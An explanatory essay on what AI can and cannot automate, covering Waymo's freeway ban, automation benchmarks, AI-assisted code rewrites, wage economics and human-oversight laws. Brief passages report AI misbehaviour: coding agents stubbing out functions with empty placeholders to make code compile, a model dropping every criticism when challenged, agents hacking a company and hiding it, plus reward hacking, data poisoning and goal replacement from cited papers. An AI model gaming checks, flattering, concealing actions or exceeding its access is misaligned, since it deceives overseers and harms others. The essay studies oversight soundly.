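Waymo stopped freeway rides in May. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars, and its report to the regulator described more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed work zones, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026). The cars returned to freeways in July. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* concludes that the fixes apparently did not fully solve the problem.

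On 5 November three Waymos entered a section of US Route 101 that was closed for construction near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which the police slow all the lanes behind them. An officer had to swerve in front of it. Waymo had said in 2024 that its cars could obey a crossing guard, but this car did not respond properly to a rarer kind of police direction.

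California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, as Kelety reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), but continued testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

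The ban is consistent with the crash figures, which compare driving on surface streets and so are weak evidence about freeways. The figures also leave out incidents without a collision. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the November construction closure, but a car that drives past road workers without touching anyone may still have come close to killing someone.

### Why rare situations are hard

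Suppose a particular awkward situation arises once every million miles. Infobae cites an estimate that a person drives about 850,000 miles in a lifetime, so many people would never encounter it. A fleet that drives four million miles a week would encounter it about four times a week. Because there are many such situations, the fleet would often encounter one of them.

People are also unprepared for most unfamiliar situations on the road, but they can draw on knowledge from outside driving. Someone who has never seen a particular freeway closure still knows that cones and flashing lights probably mean workers on the road. Landgrebe and Smith would expect machines to fail here, because no training data covers every future situation. But Waymo already had records of more than a dozen incursions into construction zones when it tried to fix the problem, so these zones were no longer new to its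 engineers, although each one is laid out differently.

Remote assistance exists largely to handle such cases, but it works only if the car detects something unusual. According to CBS News, the June recall concerned software that failed to recognise closures. When the software misses a closure, the closure does not trigger a request for help.

Cars in a fleet also repeat one another's mistakes because they run much the same software. When one human driver misreads a set of cones, the next may read them correctly, whereas three Waymos entered the same closure. But a successful correction can reach every car at once, while a lesson learned by one human driver helps hardly anyone else.

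The failed repair shows that the problem is hard, but a few months of work by one company cannot show that it is permanent. Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling over the longer term, according to an analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). People also drive into closed lanes and flooded streets. Such failures are a reason to bring back human drivers only where people would make fewer or less serious mistakes.

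### What "fully autonomous" means for a taxi

In its letter, Waymo describes its driving system as "fully autonomous". This is true in the sense that the car steers, brakes and avoids collisions without anyone driving it from inside or remotely. But the cars do not have general autonomy, because they cannot drive everywhere that people can, and they lost access to freeways in November 2026.

Whether the cars have task autonomy depends on how the task is defined. They have it for moment-to-moment driving. If the task is to take a passenger from one address to another, they have it only on trips that need no advice from a human agent. Outsiders cannot tell how many trips that is, because the companies keep the number secret.

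The passenger chooses the destination, so the cars do not have goal autonomy, and nobody needs them to. They do not have final authority either. A car can reject an agent's suggestion, but Koopman points out that it is not a legal person, so it cannot be responsible for the result. The DMV decides whether it may use a freeway.

Many people still work for the taxi service. Besides the remote agents, Waymo's letter mentions mechanics, electricians, security guards, workers who prepare the cars for passengers, and professional drivers who test the technology. None of these jobs involves driving passengers, and few require anything a machine could never do. Another AI system might eventually help the car with the cones, if it made fewer mistakes than the agents. Waymo would then have one less reason to employ people, although it might still want someone to talk to frightened passengers.

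## Paid work and the claim that judgement cannot be automated

Waymo pays remote assistants to interpret situations that are ambiguous to its cars. Many people think that judging what is going on and what to do about it will always need a person. Fernandez Macias (2026) defends a version of this view in *Can machines replace human workers?*, a paper for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The paper argues from simple definitions and presents no new data.

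### Operational and agentic work

Fernandez Macias divides human labour into two components. The *operational* component is carrying out changes that someone can specify in advance. The *agentic* component is interpreting situations, exercising judgement, adapting and innovating. A baker who weighs out flour and water according to a recipe is doing operational work. If she notices that the flour is damp today and uses less water, that is agentic. The argument then runs as follows:

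1. Machines can take over the operational component of work but not the agentic one.
2. An employer can therefore automate a job only if someone has removed the agency from it and reduced it to predefined tasks.
3. AI seems to interpret and judge, but its agency is simulated. A system with real agency would be able to refuse and resist, as human workers can.
4. AI therefore cannot fully replace human labour and keep its productive value.

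This would be a principled limit, but it would protect fewer people than it seems to. Fernandez Macias imagines a dystopian arrangement in which a few people hold all the agency and operational systems do everything else. Most workers could then lose their jobs even if the argument is right. Fernandez Macias thinks people should instead use AI to extend each worker's own abilities, which would require treating it as a public good instead of a private corporate asset.

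### Taylorism

The paper's historical example is Taylorism, named after the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor. Around 1900 Taylor timed factory workers with a stopwatch, found the quickest way of doing each task and had managers impose it on everyone. In his best-known story, a labourer at the Bethlehem steelworks went from loading 12½ tons of iron a day to 47½ by lifting, walking and resting exactly when told. Historians doubt some of the details, but the method spread widely. It moved decisions from the shop floor to a planning office, and its instructions were often precise enough for a machine to follow.

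Fernandez Macias takes this to suggest that employers have typically removed agency from work before mechanising it. If so, whether a job can be automated depends on how people organise it as well as on the tasks it contains. This helps explain why machines took over furniture-making in large factories long before they could do much in a repair workshop.

The pattern fits machines that engineers have to instruct step by step better than it fits machine learning, because a system that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to write the steps down. Nobody turned taxi driving in San Francisco into a list of prescribed movements before Waymo automated it. Waymo did choose the districts and conditions in which its cars drive, and Fernandez Macias could answer that this is also a way of reorganising the work, but the cars still have to respond to cyclists and badly parked vans that nobody specified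 in advance.

### Whether real agency is needed for the work

The meaning of "agency" changes during the argument. At first it means the ability to interpret, judge, adapt and innovate, which can be tested in a machine. Later it means the power to refuse and resist. A system might read an X-ray correctly without having that power.

If agency means the abilities, whether machines have it is an empirical question, and calling a correct reading of an X-ray "simulated" does not make it less useful to the patient. Machines may never have agency in the other sense, the power to refuse, but that wouldn't mean they do the work badly. The conclusion that AI cannot replace human labour depends on using both meanings at once, so it is largely built into the definitions.

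The case is stronger for jobs in which refusing is part of the work. An accountant should refuse to sign false accounts, and a company whose accountant could never refuse would be worse off in the long run. But AI models also refuse some work. In a recent experiment, described below, two of Anthropic's models refused one of eight research tasks, so the researchers scored them on the other seven.

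Fernandez Macias could reply that these refusals are simulated too, since the company trained the models to make them, whereas workers often resist for their own sake, to get better pay or safer conditions. This is close to Jaeger's distinction between an organism's own goals and the goals people give a program. The difference may be real, but few employers would think a system had less productive value because it didn't strike.

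Popular writers make a similar claim about taste. According to Axios' *AI's taste test* (2026), some AI optimists and some critics agree that taste is uniquely human and that nobody can teach it to a machine. The reason given in The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Will Never Have Good Taste* is that having taste mostly means finding things intolerable, while AI companies need products that accommodate everybody. The essay's author showed it to Claude Fable 5.2, which listed five flaws and withdrew all five when challenged.

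That is a serious fault in a critic. But the obstacle is commercial, by the essay's own account, and a company could sell a stubborn model to customers who wanted one, such as publishers looking for an editor.

### Whole projects for freelance clients

If machines can do only predefined tasks, they should do badly at complete projects, where someone has to decide how to meet a client's wishes and when the result is good enough. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 such projects in fields including game development, product design, architecture and data analysis. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, who sold the researchers work they had already been paid to do.

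Each project has a written brief, the files needed to do the work, and the result the professional delivered. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project and an average of 28.9 hours. The median price was $200, but some projects cost more than $10,000.

An AI agent receives the brief and files and produces its own version. Three people then compare it with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The *automation rate* is the percentage of projects for which at least two of them judge the AI's version at least as good as the professional's.

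In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects, worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Nearly half of the AI deliverables were of poor quality, more than a third were incomplete, and about 18% included corrupted files. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes. In other projects, a house looked different from one picture to the next. Some of these failures don't fit well with the division between operational and agentic work, since producing a file that opens is clearly operational.

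By November 2026, Fable 5.2 had the best score, 41.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives 17.9% for the previous model, Fable 5.1, 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best rate had risen more than sixteenfold in 13 months, although Fable 5.2 fell short on nearly three projects in five.

The index leaves out much of the work that Fernandez Macias would call agentic. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve dealing with the client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. They also made sure each brief contained enough information to do the job. The agents therefore never had to work out what a client really needed, as freelancers often do when, for example, a client asks for a new logo but needs a clearer website.

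The scores may also make people look more reliable than they are. The professional's work is the standard, so people pass by definition. A second freelancer given the same brief might often fail to match the first, but the index does not measure how often.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that AI could also learn jobs that do not exist yet. Electronic calculators replaced people who did sums for a living, but couldn't do the jobs those people moved to. An AI system that could do all of today's remote work would probably have general skills, so it could learn many new jobs as they appeared. Anyone who expects new jobs to replace the old ones therefore needs a reason to think that people will do the new work.

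### Choosing experiments

Research takes a good deal of judgement, because a researcher has to decide what to try next after each result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this judgement with eight open-ended problems in AI development, such as choosing training data for a language model.

The test separates judgement from programming. The model or human expert being tested acts as the researcher and describes an experiment in words. A separate AI, the same one for every contestant, writes the code, runs it on a single chip and reports the results. The researcher interprets the report and proposes another experiment. This continues until the experiments have used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed.

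Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each problem, after being paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field, and the best attempt became the standard for that problem. A model's efficiency is the chip time the best expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the chip time the model needed. If the expert used 40 hours of chip time and the model used 20, the model's efficiency is 2.

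Claude Opus 5.5 had an average efficiency of 2.3, so it needed about 17 hours of experiments to get as far as the best expert did in 40. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was almost certainly ahead, but the size of its lead is uncertain. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, mostly because of the expert's salary.

This is strong evidence against the claim that machines cannot do the agentic part of work, at least if "agentic" refers to abilities. Interpreting an unexpected result and changing course is what Fernandez Macias means by judging and adapting. The test also measured how well the experiments turned out rather than how much people liked them.

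By contrast, Anthropic's TASTE test has 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. In each pair, the right answer is the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that other human researchers would agree with those answers only 77% of the time. When people disagree this much about good judgement, it is hard to show whether machines have it.

People still did some things better in TasteVal. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated experiments to measure this variation. Jaffe and Sherburn also ran a version of four problems without revealing the scoring method, as is usual in real research. The efficiency of the two models they tested fell by half or slightly more. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance, and no expert attempted this version,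 so people might have done worse too.

The researchers also checked whether any submissions contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the 540 final submissions by AI models did, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. The result therefore doesn't show that machines can only recombine what people have invented.

TasteVal gave everyone the problem to solve, so it did not test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. The experiments were small, with quick and clear scores, while research at the leading companies uses far more computing power and many people at once. The experts also worked without AI advice, so the results do not show whether an expert working with Opus 5.5 would have beaten Opus 5.5 alone.

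### What the engineers did in two large rewrites

Software engineers used to advise strongly against rewriting a working program from scratch. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) cites the programmer Joel Spolsky, who called this the worst strategic mistake a software company could make. The article lists several companies that have recently done it anyway because AI has made it much cheaper.

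Bun is a tool that runs JavaScript programs. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate all 535,496 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. Sumner (2026) says in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the translation took 11 days and about $165,000 worth of AI use, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. He estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner.

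Claude wrote the code, and other copies of Claude reviewed every line of it. Sumner's part was mostly deciding how the work should proceed and noticing when it went wrong:

- He decided to use Rust, to translate everything at once, and to keep the new code as close as possible to the old.
- He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, read the resulting guide, and tried it out on three files before letting Claude loose on 1,448.
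- He read the output as it appeared and changed the instructions when he saw a problem. Copies of Claude began to disrupt one another's unfinished work, so he had the commands responsible forbidden. When he asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced troublesome functions with empty placeholders. He told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and within hours this stopped.
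- He compared much of the old and new code himself, checked that the tests were really running, and decided when to adopt the new version.

The result had 19 known new faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

The decision to adopt the new version was an exercise of final authority. The rest was judgement of the kind Fernandez Macias has in mind, and it mattered a great deal. But it seems that a machine could, in principle, do most of it. A supervising program could also notice that workers are getting in one another's way, or that a function is empty.

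GitHub, the software-hosting company, rewrote the software that runs its coding agent, Copilot. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the rewrite ran to more than 800,000 lines and took about 14.5 weeks. GitHub replaced the program piece by piece while still releasing new versions. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says the company could not have afforded such a rewrite before AI agents.

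Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that headlines credited the migration to one engineer and $120,000 worth of AI use. That engineer led most of the work but had a team's support. People reviewed the changes, and automated tests also checked them. The changes came in 128 batches averaging more than 6,000 lines, so the tests must have done much of the checking.

In both projects, the old program already defined what the new one should do, which is an advantage most work lacks. Bun also already had about 60,000 tests, written in a language that the translation did not affect. Neither rewrite shows how well AI agents can decide what a new program should do.

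A project at Anthropic came closer to testing that. Its engineers replaced the standard system for storing and tracking code with Scion, their own system with a different design. Second Thoughts' *Anthropic’s Scion* reports that seven people built it and several related tools in five months, while a similar but harder project at Google took a larger team more than four years. Seven people is a very small team for such a system, but only one person supervised the translation of Bun.

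### Comparative advantage

Even if machines eventually become better than people at all of this, including the judgement, some economists think that people would still have work because of *comparative advantage*. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other output to do it than anyone else would, even if they are slower at every task. David Ricardo made the idea famous in 1817, when he argued that England and Portugal could both gain by trading cloth for wine even though Portugal made both with less labour.

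Consider a company that needs both analyses and inspections:

| | Analyses in an hour | Inspections in an hour | Analyses given up for one inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | ½ |

The machine is better at both tasks, but in the time it takes to do one inspection it could complete two analyses. In the time the person takes to do one inspection, they could complete only half an analysis. So the person should inspect. Suppose the company needs ten inspections an hour and has one machine. Without the person, the machine spends the whole hour inspecting and completes no analyses. If the person does two of the inspections, the machine has 12 minutes left, enough for four analyses. If the person did analyses instead, they would add only one.

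This reasoning is sound, but it shows only that people could make themselves useful, not that machines need people. Its premise is that the machine is better at everything, and it would still apply if the machine could do all the work alone.

Useful work may still not pay much. The person's two inspections an hour save 12 minutes of machine time. If a machine-hour costs $5, those 12 minutes cost $1, so a company that can buy more machine time has no reason to pay the person more than $1 an hour. The limit is always a fifth of the price of a machine-hour, so it would be $100 if machine time cost $500 an hour and 10 cents if it cost 50 cents.

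Employing a person must also save the company more than it costs. If the machine takes 12 minutes to hand over the inspections, check them and correct mistakes, and could do the inspections itself in that time, the company gains nothing by employing anyone. The company may also have to provide a desk and insurance, and perhaps delay a fast process while the person works.

### Whether machine time will stay scarce

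The economics writer Noah Smith argues in "Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI" (2024) that computing power will always be limited, however much people build. If it has enough extremely valuable uses, it will be too expensive to use for ordinary work, and people can go on doing that work for good pay. But he accepts that AI might compete with people for resources such as energy, and that governments might then have to reserve some for people.

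In "We Won't Be Missed" (2025), Pascual Restrepo of Yale University assumes that AGI makes it possible to do all economically valuable work with enough computing power, and expects computing power to become abundant. Restrepo separates *bottleneck* work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, which is valuable but not essential to growth. As computing power increases, machines take over all the bottleneck work, but people may keep some of the supplementary work.

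In this model, wages move towards the cost of the computing power that would do the same work, as in the example of the $1 inspector. Workers' share of total income falls towards zero, but wages themselves need not, since a tiny share of an enormous economy could still be a good income. Further growth would come from adding computing power, and the economy would hardly shrink if people stopped working.

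In "Scenarios for the Transition to AGI" (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model an economy in which machines gradually master increasingly complex tasks. If there are always enough harder tasks left for people, wages can keep rising. If there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. Partial automation can therefore raise wages for years, because it makes people more productive at the remaining tasks, but this rise doesn't show what will happen once no such tasks remain.

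Smith and Restrepo almost entirely agree about how comparative advantage works, but they disagree about the price of machine time. Nobody can work out that price from the theory of trade, because it depends on how quickly companies can build chips and power stations and how many valuable uses they find for them.

None of this guarantees a wage that someone can live on. The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses, which could still pull carts after tractors and lorries arrived. But the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million in the early twentieth century to about three million by 1960, because for most of them the work no longer covered the cost of feed and stabling. Unlike horses, people can own shares in the machines and vote for taxes that pay everyone an income. Either could let them live well even if nobody needed their work.

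### Customers who want a person

Some customers care who does the work, unlike the company in the inspection example, which only wants the inspections done. Chess engines have played better than the world champion for two decades, yet the public still follows the human championship far more closely than contests between engines. A better engine could not change this, because spectators want to see what people can do. The value of the hospital visit that Kovács described also depends on who makes it.

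This kind of work meets all four tests for a principled limit: no machine is a human being, every person is one, the difference matters to the customer, and a person can supply what is missing. But the limit depends on customers' preferences, which can change.

Many people ask for a human being only as a way to get something else. A bank customer who demands to speak to a person may only want the problem solved, and will stop asking once the software can solve it. When films with recorded sound arrived in the late 1920s, cinemas dismissed thousands of musicians. Audiences wanted music with their films, but most did not mind that nobody in the room was playing it. People still pay to hear musicians in concert halls, where they come for the live performance itself.

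In a 2021 paper, Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni found that people preferred human to robotic labour more strongly when a purchase was meant to express something about them than when it was mainly for use.

Even a modest preference for services provided by people could support a lot of employment if rich people kept spending on them as their incomes grew. If the owners of machines always spent a tenth of their income on services that only people can provide, the people providing them would receive that tenth however rich the owners became. Restrepo's conclusion that the workers' share of income falls towards zero would not hold, because computing power could not do this work at any price. If the owners' spending on these services grew more slowly than their income, the workers' share would still shrink.

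In the 1960s William Baumol and William Bowen pointed out that a string quartet needs as many players as it did in Beethoven's day, but that musicians' pay had risen along with everyone else's. One reason is that orchestras have to compete for musicians with employers whose workers have become more productive. If machines did nearly all other work, musicians would have fewer jobs to leave for. Their pay would then depend much more on how many people wanted to hear them and how many others wanted to play.

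Jobs like these might also involve less judgement than they do now. A patient may want a nurse to sit with them and explain the treatment, even if an AI system makes the diagnosis and chooses the drugs. That would largely reverse the roles in Fernandez Macias's account, where machines carry out instructions and people make the judgements.

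## Laws and codes that keep a person in charge

If an AI system chose a patient's drugs and the nurse only explained them, someone would still have to answer for a wrong choice. Many laws and company codes therefore reserve final authority for people, or at least require that a person be able to step in. People can support these rules without believing that machines lack any particular ability, and some support them because they expect machines to become very capable.

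### Reasons for reserving decisions

Someone must be answerable when a decision causes harm. The victim can normally demand an explanation, compensation or punishment from whoever made the decision, but a machine owns nothing and does not fear prison. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, a speech to AI experts at the Vatican on 30 October, Pope Leo XIV (2026) opposed giving AI systems rights or legal personhood. He said this could obscure human responsibility and leave injured people facing a "faceless entity" (translation from Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’*).

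This reason requires a person or organisation to be responsible for the machine, but not to approve each of its decisions. A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite that she did nothing to encourage, and a taxi company can pay for its cars' crashes in the same way. Legislators could even make a machine a legal person, much as they did with companies, with its own insurance. But victims often want more than money. They may want whoever harmed them to understand what happened and regret it, which insurance cannot provide.

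People may also be owed a human decision about their lives. Leo said that putting someone on a list of suspects or in a border-control database risks reducing them to a piece of data. On this view, an asylum seeker is entitled to a hearing from someone who knows what it is to be afraid, even if a machine would reach the same verdict. Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has given this idea some legal force by restricting decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. The person can consent to such a decision, but can still contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Some people would gladly consent, for example because they expect officials to be prejudiced against them.

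Another reason to keep a person in charge is that values conflict. In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) distinguishes decisions based on facts from decisions based on judgement. Whether a tumour is cancerous is a question of fact, so patients should want the most accurate diagnosis, whether it comes from a person or a machine. But Schneier thinks there is "no factual answer" to how many immigrants a country should admit, or whether one person's right to play music outweighs a neighbour's right to quiet. He suggests that people could work out the rules, and machines could apply them and pass hard cases back. He thinks people will "likely" keep making the fundamental value judgements.

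The lack of a factual answer doesn't by itself show that people should decide. If a question has no correct answer, a machine can't get it wrong, and a coin toss would settle the dispute about the music too. The argument also needs the premise that those who have to live under a rule have a right to help make it. With that premise, the argument holds even if moral questions have correct answers, as many philosophers believe. A wise foreign king would have no right to rule a country against its will, and the same could be said of a wise machine.

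One reader replied on Schneier's blog that people's moral answers can depend on whether they have had lunch, and that a machine might be better at finding the best policy once a society had decided how to combine its members' values. That may be true, but deciding how to combine those values is itself a value judgement. If a policy would bring 900 people a small gain and 100 people a heavy loss, someone who adds up gains and losses might accept it, but someone who gives priority to the worst-off would not.

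Value judgements also arise in tasks that seem factual. Suppose a cancer test has two settings. One misses two cancers in every 1,000 patients and sends 100 healthy people for a biopsy, while the other misses five cancers and sends only 30 healthy people. Choosing the first setting means accepting 70 more needless biopsies to find three more cancers. A health service has to decide whether that is worthwhile, but it can decide once and let a machine apply the setting to millions of patients. Schneier's argument therefore supports human authority over the rules more than over individual cases.

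The last reason is that people may need to correct a system whose aims or judgement turn out to be faulty. They may lose some useful output if they stop a system that was working well, but they may lose far more if they cannot stop one that is working badly. This argument assumes only that people will sometimes notice a serious fault, not that they are generally wiser than the machine.

### Two papers against full autonomy

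Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, develop the argument about correction. They work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and rank AI agents by how much control people give up:

| Type of system | What the AI model controls | What people control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | How the program runs |
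| Router | Which path the program takes | What happens on each path |
| Tool call | Which tool to use and what to give it | Which functions the program performs |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, when and how | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, since it writes and runs new code | Nothing |

They then consider how greater autonomy affects 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and efficiency. It can both help and harm some of them. An agent that needs less guidance can save its user time, but the user may then spend that time finding and fixing its mistakes. For safety, security and privacy, they conclude that the risks grow as people give up control. Up to the fourth level, developers decide which code an agent can use, so they can, for instance, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may do something developers did not foresee,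 and may even get around a safeguard.

Mitchell and colleagues also discuss the case for full autonomy, whose supporters say that such systems could help scientists understand human intelligence and compensate for human error and irrationality. Some also say that AGI would be fully autonomous by nature and could help end hunger or limit climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that if anyone builds AGI, people should always keep some control over it. They find no clear benefit in full autonomy, although they accept that more autonomous systems can be more helpful. Their view is best read as a claim that semi-autonomous systems could provide most of the benefits at less risk.

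Since Mitchell and colleagues wrote, agents that write and run code have become everyday tools for programmers. Claude did both when it translated Bun. Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", so an agent that cannot leave a restricted workspace might not count. By that definition, whether an agent is fully autonomous depends more on its restrictions than on whether it writes code.

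Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews hurried to their stations before people compared the report with other warning systems and discovered the error. This is a good argument for checking one source against another before doing something irreversible. It is less clear that a person had to do the checking, because a program can also compare a warning with radar data. But few people would want a program to have final authority over the response.

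*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes systems that pursue set objectives, systems that also adapt to changes around them, and systems that develop their own objectives. It defines a fully autonomous system as one that develops its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight.

They give 12 arguments against such systems. The most serious is that an AI could threaten humanity's existence if it replaced its assigned goal with a harmful one. Others concern known faults, such as *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well without doing what its makers wanted. They also point out that attackers can corrupt a system by adding a few dozen false examples to its training data.

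Some of the arguments are weaker. Adewumi and colleagues say that AI inherits bias and deceitfulness from people, and that these traits have persisted in every human generation. If so, a human supervisor may have them too. They also cite a count of AI incidents in the news that stayed below 100 for about seven years and rose above 600 after early 2023. But far more people were using AI by then, and more journalists were writing about it.

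Adewumi and colleagues think that companies should add human oversight even where full automation is possible and profitable, because it is humane and gives workers time to learn new skills. This would be a reason to employ someone even if the machine had no faults, but not necessarily a reason to let that person overrule it.

Adewumi and colleagues answer six objections. Some people say that human involvement slows progress, and Adewumi and colleagues reply that removing people from the process would leave humans with nothing meaningful to contribute. Others trust friendly AI, safety procedures or agents that cooperate with people. Adewumi and colleagues welcome safety work but say that existing methods offer no guarantees. Another objection, based on Immanuel Kant's philosophy, is that a truly autonomous agent follows universal moral principles and so must be ethical, to which they reply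 that people are autonomous and still start wars.

The remaining objection is that full autonomy is unattainable. Some philosophers argue that an AI could never have a rational reason to change its final goal, because doing so would make it less likely to achieve that goal. Adewumi and colleagues reply that being able to reconsider one's goals is a mark of intelligence, and that recent models have shown signs of it. They have to reject the objection because they want to forbid full autonomy, which would be pointless if it were impossible.

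They also refuse to put a time limit on their position because, they say, some of their arguments will always hold. That is plausible for the claim that people need a meaningful part in society, but less so for the concern about reward hacking, which better training methods might prevent.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act sets special requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many of those that sort job applications, assess creditworthiness or help the police and courts. Under Article 14, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

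- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or ignore, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely with a button or similar procedure.

The article requires oversight that suits the risks, the setting and how autonomous the system is, but a person does not have to approve every output. The requirements are strictest for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though lawmakers can exempt the police and border authorities where they consider this requirement disproportionate.

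Organisations that use high-risk systems must also make sure that the people who oversee them are competent to do so, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Act also says that overseers need training, support and the authority to act.

These duties do not apply yet. Most high-risk systems were due to come under Article 14 on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force six days earlier, delayed this. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

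Even then, the rules will not cover many existing systems. A system already on the market before the relevant date comes under them only if its design later changes significantly, though special provisions apply to public authorities. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt from Article 14 for years.

### Weapons and decisions about life

The US Department of Defense set out its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. It requires such weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

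This does not require a human in the loop for each attack. A commander may exercise judgement beforehand by deciding to send a weapon into a certain area, for a limited time, to attack a certain type of target. If the weapon cannot stay within the time and place the commander intended, it must break off or get further instructions from an operator.

The directive also requires the armed forces to test the weapons under realistic conditions and train the people who operate them. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if the military need is urgent. The directive exempts some defensive weapons from review, including ones that protect ships and bases from attacks too fast for anyone to approve each shot. An operator must still supervise these weapons and be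 able to stop them.

The United States has been stricter about nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, it promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to a president's decision to start or stop using them.

Leo XIV goes further than the directive, saying that people must never delegate certain decisions. He wants "effective, informed and responsible" human oversight of any decision that affects someone's life or liberty or involves force. This implies that overseers must be able to change the outcome, know enough about the case to do so sensibly, and answer for the result. An officer who approved a list of targets without time to read it would fail at least the second requirement.

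Leo also urged governments to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons at a meeting in Geneva in November. His predecessor, Pope Francis, told G7 leaders in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. That principle would forbid some weapons that the US directive allows.

Neither pope can enforce such a rule. In the October speech, Leo said people already know many of the right principles but lack institutions to put them into practice. The Associated Press' *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* reports that he considered this the most urgent problem.

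### Microsoft's draft code

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a 37-page draft "Humanist AI Code of Conduct" for its own AI models. WAM's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) quotes the code's "single overriding objective", which is that people keep meaningful control over AI. Most of the reported rules govern the models' behavior. The models must never resist correction or shutdown, expand their own goals or hide their reasoning from the people who review them. Digital Trends' *Microsoft's new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that a model must fail a task if it can complete it only by breaking a rule.

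The draft also sets an order of priority. Absolute prohibitions, such as the one on helping to make weapons capable of mass harm, come first. Next come the policies of the operator, the business that offers the model to its customers, followed by the user's wishes. A bank's assistant would therefore refuse a user who asked it to ignore the bank's policy, and the bank could not authorise the assistant to break an absolute prohibition.

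These rules preserve people's power to stop a model, but someone still has to notice that it needs stopping, which may be difficult. In an interview for Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control*, Suleyman cited an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company and at times tried to hide what they had done.

Microsoft accepts in the draft that keeping people in control may limit what AI can do. It writes that it wants useful and safe AI "even if that means compromising on ultimate generality, autonomy, or capability", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 2%*. This compromise would be unnecessary if autonomous systems were bound to work worse than supervised ones.

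Microsoft has not yet trained any models on its code of conduct. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that the company invited public comments for six weeks and planned to publish a revised version towards the end of 2026, which would guide its models from 2027. Because the code is company policy, Microsoft can change it again.

### Whether the requirement is permanent

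A moral reason for keeping people in charge can apply to every possible machine. If an asylum seeker is owed a decision by a human being, no software could provide it, however good. The same is true if citizens have a right to make their own laws. These are reasons of principle, and they might remain valid for ever.

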